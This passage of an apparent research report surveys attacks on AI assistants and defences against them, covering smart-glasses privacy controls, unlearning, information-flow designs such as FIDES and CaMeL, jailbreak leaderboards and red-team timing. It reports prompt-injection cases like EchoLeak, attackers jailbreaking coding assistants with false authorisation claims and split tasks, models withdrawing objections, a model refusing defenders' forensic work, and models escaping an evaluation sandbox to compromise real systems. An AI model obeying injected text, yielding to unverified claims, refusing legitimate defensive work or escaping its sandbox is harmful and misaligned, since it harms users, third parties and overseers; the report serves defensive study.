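The timing figures also contain mistakes. Yu and colleagues report average delays of 0.6 seconds for the gate, 22.3 for the altered model and 12.5 for the output guard. These add up to 35.4 seconds, but the paper gives the total as 45.4 and concludes that UNSEEN is 1.7% faster than the undefended attack, which takes 46.2. With the correct sum, it would be 23% faster.

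The gate's average delay is also impossible. Ninety per cent of its checks took at most 420.8 milliseconds and none took more than 741.3, so the average cannot exceed

0.9 × 420.8 + 0.1 × 741.3 ≈ 453 milliseconds.

The paper gives 612.1. The figures would be consistent if somebody had swapped the average with the 90th percentile.

These slips do not affect the main result, and correcting the total would make UNSEEN look better. A more serious problem is that, according to Yu and colleagues, the altered model is faster because it produces profiles from its own weights, while the undefended attack looks people up in a collection of public information. The defended system therefore had three new controls and also no longer looked anyone up. Some of the fall in the scores may come from the missing lookup, which an attacker would have no reason to accept.

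The paper links to its code and data, so other researchers may be able to work out which conditions the scores belong to. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a reply, a replication or a corrected version.

### An attacker who owns the glasses

UNSEEN mainly claims that three coordinated controls are harder to bypass than one. Yu and colleagues rate the full system's resistance to bypass as high and that of the single controls as medium or low, but they base these ratings on argument. Their study used an attack that predates UNSEEN and was not adapted to it. As Nasr and colleagues found with filters, success against an existing attack is weak evidence of success against the next one. *PhySE*, from an overlapping team, describes a newer attack that cuts the average time needed to build a profile from 43.3 seconds to 10.5, but does not test it against UNSEEN.

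A bigger difficulty is that the gate runs on glasses that belong to the attacker. Yu and colleagues call it a reference monitor, but a reference monitor must resist tampering. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reported that people were physically disabling the recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film covertly. Software that a manufacturer has locked may be harder to defeat than a light, but an attacker could also buy glasses without a gate.

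Yu and colleagues expect the other two controls to catch what a modified device lets through. That is reasonable if the attacker relies on a commercial assistant whose provider runs the model and the guard. But in the attack Bi and colleagues studied, an open-weight model and the software that planned the conversation ran on a desktop computer. A con artist with a similar setup would control all three layers. He could leave out all three controls at once, making their failures perfectly correlated.

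UNSEEN is therefore more plausible as protection against opportunists who use ordinary products as sold. Even this requires manufacturers to want a gate, and at least one has worked in the opposite direction. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta removed code for a face-recognition feature called NameTag one day after WIRED journalists found it in an app installed on 50 million phones. Horne noted that the feature did not appear to have been switched on. A gate like UNSEEN's would have to run face recognition on everyone in view, so a manufacturer would need to persuade the public that it used the results only to protect people.

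### Whether models really forget

The unlearning control has a different weakness, because other methods have often hidden information without removing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes attempts to recover knowledge that several methods had supposedly erased. For facts learned in a model's original training, the attempts recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy for every method tested, provided the method had left the model's other abilities intact. The methods tested included RMU, which UNSEEN's method adapts.

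*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data can restore forgotten content, so a developer who updates a model for an unrelated purpose may accidentally undo the protection. *POPS* (2026) describes an attack on models that handle both images and text, which recovered a large fraction of the erased sensitive information across several unlearning methods. None of these studies tested UNSEEN's version of unlearning, which may do better, but the UNSEEN paper gives no evidence that it does.

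Making a model forget a person is also harder than making it forget a fact. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of records. They then used seven unlearning methods to remove some of these people and questioned the models about them in several ways. The table shows results for one 8-billion-parameter model after five people were removed.

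| Version of the model | Gives a forgotten person's details | Names a forgotten person from details or images | Gives a retained person's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| After NPO | 97.1% | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| After MMUnlearner (language version) | 14.3% | 20.0% | 64.0% |
| After R2MU | 8.6% | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Never trained on these people | 8.1% | 13.6% | 7.7% |

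NPO barely changed anything. R2MU, which redirects internal representations as UNSEEN's method does, made the model forget the five people but also the other 55. UNSEEN's training includes a term meant to prevent this, but only a test of the same kind would show whether it works.

MMUnlearner seems a less reasonable compromise when the questions are reversed. For facts the model had originally known in both directions, it could give a forgotten person's detail only 4% of the time, but could name the person from the detail 60% of the time. The second direction would help the con artist, who starts with a face or a name badge and wants to know whom he is talking to. Sun and colleagues also found that removing five people usually left more recoverable information about them than removing one did. Yu and colleagues' plot shows a single forgotten person, while a public service might receive thousands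 of removal requests.

Even perfect unlearning would not stop an attacker from supplying the information again. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can reason about forgotten material as soon as somebody puts it into the input. They discuss dangerous knowledge and explicitly leave privacy aside, but their argument applies closely here because UNSEEN's threat model assumes an attacker who can collect the target's public profiles. If the nurse's choir has a web page, an attacker can give its text to the model, which then doesn't need to remember her. The defence would then depend on the output guard, which Yu and colleagues rate as the easiest control to bypass.

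The defence can also run on the target's side, where the attacker cannot switch it off. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests language models that follow a suspicious conversation one message at a time and advise the person being deceived. A good adviser has to identify what is wrong, for instance that the other party has no authority to ask for a document, and not just react to urgent wording or a mention of payment. Every model received the same prewritten conversations, so this study did not include an adaptive attacker either. For face-to-face conversations, the nurse would also have to wear a microphone, which would record everyone she talks to, although few of them would be trying to deceive her.

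## Designs that track data from its source to an action

In *information-flow control*, a system labels data with its source and secrecy, passes the labels on to anything it makes from that data, and checks them before it acts. For example, it can record that the small print beside the astrolabe came from a card in a public room, and refuse to let text from such a source determine whom the visitor's phone contacts. Filters struggle with this print because it may read like a genuine notice.

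### How labels protect a message

Suppose the visitor asks her assistant to text her friend Maya the name of their hotel and the closing time on a sign. Small print on the sign tells AI assistants to copy their messages to a marketing number.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label for tracking data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything made from two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

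| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor makes her request | The request, including Maya's name | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the sign | Closing time and small print | Untrusted | Anyone |
| It opens a note the visitor wrote | Hotel name | Trusted | The visitor and Maya |
| It writes the message | Closing time and hotel name | Untrusted | The visitor and Maya |

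A message may be sent only if the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted, and every recipient is allowed to read it. The text of the message may be untrusted. The message to Maya passes. A copy to the marketing number fails because the number came from the sign, even if the small print sounds harmless. It would also fail the secrecy check, since the marketing office may not read the hotel's name.

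A language model mixes everything it reads, so the system has to assume that each input influenced the whole output. If the model that chooses the recipient has read the sign, even "Maya" becomes untrusted, and the rule blocks the harmless message too. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by replacing the sign's text with a placeholder. The planning model can put the placeholder in a message without reading the text. When the task requires finding the closing time, a second model with no access to tools reads the sign, and FIDES stores the answer behind another placeholder.

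Sometimes the planning model needs a small piece of information from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A developer can give it only a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of an attacker's influence. An attacker could still gain more influence through many such answers.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), makes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the developer's policies before each tool call. For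 the museum visitor, the program would read the sign, have the second model extract the closing time, fetch the hotel's name and send both to Maya.

The design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent can take only the actions in its plan, in an order the plan allows. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, such as suggesting tomorrow if the museum closes before five, but it cannot add a branch. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter is correct.

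A fixed plan stops many attacks without labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97 pairs, the attack needed an action that no plan for the task would contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed within the plan, for example by changing the details of a payment the user had requested, so stopping those attacks requires labels and policies.

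### Attacks stopped and tasks left undone

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers read them and judged that none was a real breach. No real attack succeeded against an ordinary agent with policies either, so the policies provide the security, and the placeholders mainly help the agent complete tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

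| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple averages are 84%, 42% and 50%. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16. Travel is the exception because the policies let most travel tools run on untrusted data as long as no secret leaked, so the placeholders only hindered the agent. Many failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

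CaMeL also stops nearly all attacks in such tests, with a similar loss in completed tasks. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate with them off.

*MetaPermit* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with the low attack rates. In that study, CaMeL often prevented the attack but also failed to do the user's task. This happened in 5,581 runs, and in 4,706 of them the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. An agent that stops early is safe only because it does so little. Some of these failures are probably due to the test, which ran CaMeL on a model it had not been adjusted for.

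CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on a set of professional tasks that several agents share. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The extra computing is moderate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, CaMeL used about 3.3 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. In those tests, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

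Fixed benchmarks are becoming less useful for judging these designs. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit from adding it. The better argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so it should also hold against an adaptive attacker if its assumptions are true.

### Where labels get lost

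The assumption that an agent's request can be trusted fails when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent notifications. The coordinator put text from the database into its instructions to the third agent, which treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request. An instruction hidden in the database therefore became part of the third agent's plan, and that agent sent private data to an outsider, even though all three agents had worked as designed.

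The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if even one tool returns untrusted data. To fix this, they give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner never reads. In their main test, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. The second channel lowered task completion on the professional tasks by 3.2 points, in addition to the drop CaMeL had already caused.

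Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's decisions. Garby and colleagues describe a case, slightly simplified here, in which a public variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the variable, so CaMeL leaves it labelled public, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get the planner to write such a program, which is hard when the planner never reads untrusted text. Still, CaMeL's interpreter does not fully enforce secrecy. FIDES has a similar gap by design. It is meant to stop only direct flows of secret data, because blocking every indirect flow would make most agents useless.

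Garby and colleagues built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its label tracking is correct. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, partly because a plan can *endorse* untrusted data, meaning explicitly accept it as trusted. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish the attacker's payment from the intended one in this case, because the user chose to trust the file.

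A more ordinary risk is that a developer forgets a label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's tools for building agents. If a developer doesn't label a tool, the system treats its results as trusted and public, so an unlabeled web search tool could bring in hostile text as though the developer had written it. The opposite default would be safer but would block more harmless actions. Even with correct labels, one untrusted item in the main model's context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item. The system can then ask the user to approve a blocked action, which brings back the problem of tired users who approve everything.

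### Agents that work by sight

A program can specify "send this to Maya" in advance, but an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen has to know where to click. The same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, so policies for clicks are also hard to write.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planner writes a program with branches for everything it predicts might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A separate vision model then identifies what is on the screen and supplies coordinates, while the program selects which branch to follow. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

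The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, when the agent is allowed five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 109 tasks without the defence. With the defence, it solved 62 of those within five attempts, but only 31 on the first.

They also report a 19% improvement for a small model, UI-TARS, but they gave the defended agent three attempts and counted as successes 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot score automatically. The undefended agent solved 60 of the other 339 tasks. The defended agent, using plans written by a more capable model, solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three.

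Overhead was low, at 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES needed 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

The design stops text on the screen from adding an action, but an attacker can still influence which planned action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. If the plan includes dismissing cookie notices, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and land on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and cross-checking with a second vision model, but they found attacks that evaded both checks.

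### Keeping apps apart

*Execution isolation* sandboxes apps, as a phone does, so that they don't share one context the way GPT Actions do. Without it, a malicious taxi app could tell the model to inflate a rival's fares. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own copy of the model and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and passes them to the right app. Apps can communicate only through the hub, in a fixed format and with the user's permission.

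The design assumes that any app may be malicious, but that the hub, the model and the computer they run on are not compromised. In case studies and attacks from an existing benchmark, it prevented apps from stealing one another's data or changing one another's behaviour. It completed the same test tasks as an unprotected system and took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the queries.

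This is a much smaller loss than with CaMeL or FIDES, but isolation also guarantees less. It limits how far an attack can spread but doesn't control what happens inside the app that reads the hostile text. If one app both reads and sends email, an attacker could still use a malicious message to misuse that app's powers. A developer could combine the two approaches by isolating the apps and tracking data within each one.

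### Controlling what an assistant sees and shows

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) works closer to the sensor. It is meant for assistants that watch a shared screen, where a password may appear beside the error message the user wants explained. It separately controls what the assistant may observe, retain and say. If a terminal shows a support ticket and a secret key, the system removes the key before the model receives the text, keeps it out of memory and holds back any answer that contains it. It also removes text that looks like an instruction to the assistant.

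Unlike CaMeL, PerceptFence recognises sensitive text by its form, so it offers no guarantee against text in an unfamiliar form. Negi and Beshane tested it on 480 artificial screens, using software that converts pictures of text into characters. The software garbled 592 of the 1,560 planted secrets and personal details beyond recovery. PerceptFence removed 889 of the remaining 968 (91.8%), compared with 58.1% for Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal data. The 592 excluded items would matter if the assistant received the picture itself, because it might read them better than the software did.

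On types of screen that its rules were not written for, PerceptFence removed 97.4% of the secrets but also nearly a quarter of the useful text. It deleted one server's address all 45 times it appeared, although an engineer might have been asking about that server. In a separate test with disguised text, it removed only 39.8% overall. For disguises its rules did not cover, it removed 15.4%, compared with 23.8% for Presidio.

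Processing took about 34 millionths of a second, not counting screen capture and reading. The published version has no live capture and no memory that lasts between sessions, and it gets the type of scene from the test data. In the test with disguised text, the full system did no better than the redaction step alone, so the controls on memory and output are still unproven.

Limiting output by rule is an older idea than these assistants. In *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (2017), Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues proposed that the operating system restrict what augmented-reality apps may display. On a car's windscreen, for example, a rule could make virtual objects transparent whenever they would cover a pedestrian. The system could apply this rule without judging whether the app was malicious or badly designed. However, it would need to know where the pedestrian was, so a sensor attack that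 hid the pedestrian would also defeat the rule.

### Harm that correct labels allow

A label records where data came from, not whether the data is true. If somebody has moved the museum's sign, the system can correctly mark its text as untrusted and still send Maya the wrong directions. A stricter rule could require the message's text to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never pass on text from a sign. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of harm in their main policy. Their example is an email that makes the second model produce an empty summary, which changes no action and leaks nothing.

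Cameras make the problem harder because anyone can put an object in view. Nearly everything smart glasses capture is therefore untrusted, and a rule against acting on untrusted data would prevent them from responding to their surroundings. A self-driving car cannot follow such a rule, since its brakes have to respond to lidar data. Labels are most useful where the important choices, such as a recipient or an amount, can come from somewhere other than the scene.

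They also don't protect against the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's first prompt as one of three gaps in that design, along with manipulated output and leaks through side channels such as timing. The con artist who asks his glasses about the nurse is the authorised user, so his request counts as trusted. A confidentiality label could in principle bar him from reading her profile, but he could omit the label as easily as he could omit UNSEEN's gate.

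### Where research on defences is thin

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers published up to April 2026 into a grid. Its seven rows are the underlying model, reasoning, memory, tools, cooperation between agents, the software supply chain, and governance. Its four columns describe how an attack unfolds: at once, within a session, across sessions, or at no clear moment, as with a hidden flaw in the model's training.

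Research concentrates on jailbreaks of the model and on prompt injection through tools. Only 18 of the papers are mainly about defences, and 7 of the 28 cells contain no defence, although researchers have documented attacks in 3 of them. The two slowest kinds of attack on the top three layers cover 6 of the 28 cells (21%) but have 9 of the 144 entries (6.3%). No benchmark in the survey tests these slow attacks at any layer, so none of the scores cover a false label that stays in an assistant's memory.

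One person did all the sorting, and Chu does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. The survey also leaves out most company reports, so some defences in use may be missing. But Chu included 26 recent papers with few citations because they addressed thinly covered areas, so the gaps among published papers may be wider than the counts suggest. None of the seven layers is a sensor, and the survey excludes attacks on conventional vision models and physical hardware.

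## What deployed systems and real attackers show

Researchers designed nearly all the attacks described so far and chose targets they could measure, while criminals look for profit. Outsiders rarely see how criminals work. In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, published an analysis of some attackers' prompt logs, which coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex store on the user's own machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake.

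### What the logs contain

Talos describes about ten operations in detail but does not give the number of logs or attackers. It counts the recorded sessions for a few of the operations: five for a bulk-mail operation, 64 for a Portuguese speaker who tested Brazilian websites, and two very long ones for a Chinese speaker whose assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions.

Some attackers claimed authorisation by saying they owned the target, and others called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Talos also gives no rate for how often a plain claim of this kind was enough, only the phrase "most of the time". That phrase may describe only the tricks that worked, not all the requests the attackers made, so it cannot be used as an attack success rate.

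Models sometimes objected, but often too late or only briefly. One person with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model became suspicious only after it had delivered a basic version, and by then the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In the bulk-mail case, the model warned that the recipients had never signed up, then withdrew the objection after a single unverified claim that they had. It also came up with its own innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, though the data contradicted it.

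A fraud operator saved the claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, where it became part of every later session. A false label in the museum guide's memory would persist in the same way, but in the fraud case the user planted the entry.

Talos also found attackers dividing risky work between sessions and files. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into organisations, which gave separate stages of an intrusion to more than a dozen specialised agents. No agent had the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. The operators succeeded in a series of break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

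This is the best field evidence that a check on a single request can lack the information to recognise an attack. It is not conclusive, because Talos also notes that some attackers run uncensored models, which have no safeguards, on their own computers. If Hephaestus used such models for part of its work, splitting the task doesn't explain all of the missing refusals.

Providers have begun to monitor behaviour across conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reviews of an account's behaviour over time, which can lead to tighter restrictions or a ban. Splitting a task between sessions on one account should therefore help an attacker less than it used to. But Axios reported that some of the attackers seemed to be using stolen company accounts. In that case, the account's history would mix the attacker's requests with those of the victim's employees.

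### Attackers at work and attackers in laboratories

Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful aims and four families of jailbreak technique. The attackers in Talos' logs don't seem to have needed such elaborate methods. Researchers keep trying because they want to find out whether a defence can fail, but a criminal can stop at the first method that works or switch to another model. One Spanish-speaking attacker argued for a long time with a model that refused, then moved to an uncensored one, which complied.

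The two groups also mean different things by success. A laboratory test usually ends when the model produces the forbidden text or action. A criminal still has to gain something from it, such as access or data. The Portuguese speaker's assistant built and ran a password-guessing tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords and never logged in. A French-speaking attacker with an AI-built system had a list of 9,180 computers and appears to have collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Those 54 cases matter, but whether a model complies with a request is a poor measure of how much harm follows.

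The logs come from people careless enough to expose them. A skilled attacker who deletes logs would not appear in the collection, so its lack of sophisticated jailbreaks is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. The collection may also make safeguards look worse than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves a few lines of text, while a working operation can leave thousands of files for researchers to find.

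Talos could not always tell who was a criminal. One workspace listed the systems a client had authorised for testing, the payment for each kind of flaw, and more than 40 findings. Talos judged that it probably belonged to a legitimate researcher.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic points out in its policy for Claude Fable 5 that a security tester and an attacker can send a model the same request. Breaking into systems is part of a tester's normal work, and the difference is who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic expected to block such work until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

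OpenAI checks some users' identities and gives them less restrictive safeguards. In its tests, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. Through vetting, OpenAI learns something about the user that a filter could not get from the prompt, but vetting would not reveal that a user's account had later been stolen.

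Blocking everyone can also hinder defenders. Cisco Talos reported that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response to the attack.

### Two disclosed failures

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security found it, and the public learned of it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve that email along with confidential files. Its answer could then carry some of the confidential data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything.

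Aim Security's researchers got past all the safeguards Microsoft had along the data's path from the input through the model to the output. A filter checked for injected instructions, another control removed links to outside sites, and the browser restricted which sites the page could contact.

Every ordinary permission in this case was correct. The outsider was allowed to send an email, and the employee was allowed to read the files. The danger arose when the model combined the outsider's text with company secrets, a combination that information-flow labels are meant to track. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Only Microsoft and its customers have the records needed to check that statement.

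The second case has a known victim. According to Talos, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during an approved evaluation in which some safeguards had been deliberately relaxed. They found and combined real vulnerabilities, and compromised production systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The failure began with the models' decisions and carried through to their actions, without an outside attacker or false input. Because other safeguards had been relaxed, much depended on the sandbox.

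OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, encrypting the models' files and monitoring every internal run in which an Astra model uses tools. Staff receive alerts and can stop a run. The company also added tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. The failure happened in a test rather than in a finished product, but it caused damage outside the company that ran the test.

### The same attacks on different products

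Companies usually test their own products with their own methods, so their results are hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI put leading models through the same set of attacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester assembled another 500 from the same blocks.

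The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests from one area, then on a larger sample. If it worked on at least half of each sample, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
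|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert attacks on Grok were about 12 times as likely to be universal as random ones (77% against 6.3%). On Gemini, they were about 26 times as likely. The costs assume the attacker already has the team's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

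The zeros are encouraging but don't rule out rare weaknesses. If one in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate more than 100,000 would be universal.

The automatic judge also made universal jailbreaks hard to detect. Compared with human verdicts, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those error rates, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to reach the threshold, a measured rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The tests found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. The difference may reflect better safeguards, but an attack close to the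 threshold could easily have gone uncounted. The judge's mistakes are probably concentrated in certain kinds of answer, because it would be unlikely to have found those ten if the mistakes were spread evenly. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks but found no sign that this changed the ranking of the models.

The team also published a minimum standard, under which no attack that is in its collection or easy to find should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Other companies already use defences that stop these attacks, so a model that fails is easier to break than it needs to be. Passing does not show that a model is secure, because the tests leave out agents and attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

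For companies that fail, the researchers recommend several layers, including input and output filters that take the conversation history into account, activation probes like those in Constitutional Classifiers++, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer before the model disguises it. They also recommend testing combinations of attacks and training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

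The leaderboard supports this advice only indirectly. Its two strongest models come from companies that have spent over a year building layered defences, but the team tested complete products without switching layers off, so the results cannot show which layer stopped an attack. The advice also includes using independent filters. OpenAI has a similar aim: it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to make their failures less correlated. Somebody would have to run the same attacks through both the refusals and the filters to find out whether that works, as Yang did with rules and judges.

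### How much time expert testers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has its own experts attack leading models and gives the results to the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time on one as on the other. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

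In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports that the time needed to break a model's safeguards rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Attacks took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for some other kinds of harm. Differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so Davies credits engineering work on safeguards for the improvement.

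The figures since then do not form a trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the earlier result of seven hours, but the model and the kind of harm were different.

The time needed to break a defence depends on the attackers' tools as well as the defence. In more than 3,700 hours of human testing, only one attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fully succeeded. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that an automated method had also beaten them, using only information about whether the system had blocked each input. Hours of human testing had been a reasonable measure of the defence's strength until a program could replace much of that work. UK AISI has since also worked on the monitors that companies use to watch their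 own models, and in November 2026 it warned that one component of the tests for these monitors can undermine claims that they are reliable.

GPT-5.6 shows how much the choice of test matters. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's report on the model says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The leaderboard, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, found none. These results are compatible because UK AISI's testers could develop new attacks for the model, while the leaderboard used a fixed collection. OpenAI had also dealt with the reported attacks before release, though UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

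### Attempts that nobody outside can count

Public disclosures mostly cover attacks that worked, so outsiders can't calculate how often a defence fails in use without knowing how many attacks it blocked. Fifty reported jailbreaks would indicate a terrible safeguard if there were 100 attempts, but an excellent one if there were ten million. The provider has a record of blocked requests, but may have only an estimate of how many attacks succeeded, because it may not recognise those that succeeded without triggering anything.

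Companies publish some totals from their tests. SC Media reported that a public reward programme for Claude Fable 5 had attracted about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. Two in 100,000 is not the failure rate against criminals, because the participants were seeking a reward under the programme's rules, and many of the attempts may have been variations on the same failed idea.

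OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated testing of GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for one measured part of its automated testing of Astra. The smaller figure does not mean that OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly, because it excludes the rest of that work and better attacking programs can find more weaknesses in less time.

Reported jailbreaks are hard to compare because there is no common standard for their severity, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for cyberattacks, based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to discover. Without such a scale, a serious failure and a trivial one count the same. Yet the severity of a single case can matter more than the number of cases. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports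 that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks.

Successful disclosure also changes the system. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, outside researchers could no longer remove safeguards one at a time from the vulnerable version to see which combination would have stopped the leak. Companies have good reason to fix flaws quickly, but as a result the public record mostly describes versions of systems that no longer exist.

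The attackers typed their requests, and EchoLeak began with an email, so none of these incidents started with a false reading from a camera, microphone or lidar. In the logs, the closest case to an attack on a physical sensor is the Chinese speaker's attempt to watch live security cameras without permission, but the cameras were the target and did not supply the assistant's information. No publicly confirmed attack appears to have spanned physical sensing, inference and output. The evidence for that danger comes from experiments, such as the manipulated answers on Meta's glasses and the conversations among volunteers in Bi and colleagues' study.

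The lack of confirmed incidents is only weakly reassuring, because this kind of harm would be unusually hard to report. If a stranger used smart glasses to identify a nurse in a café, she might remember a pleasant conversation and a fraudulent message a week later, but she would have no reason to connect them and no log to give to researchers.
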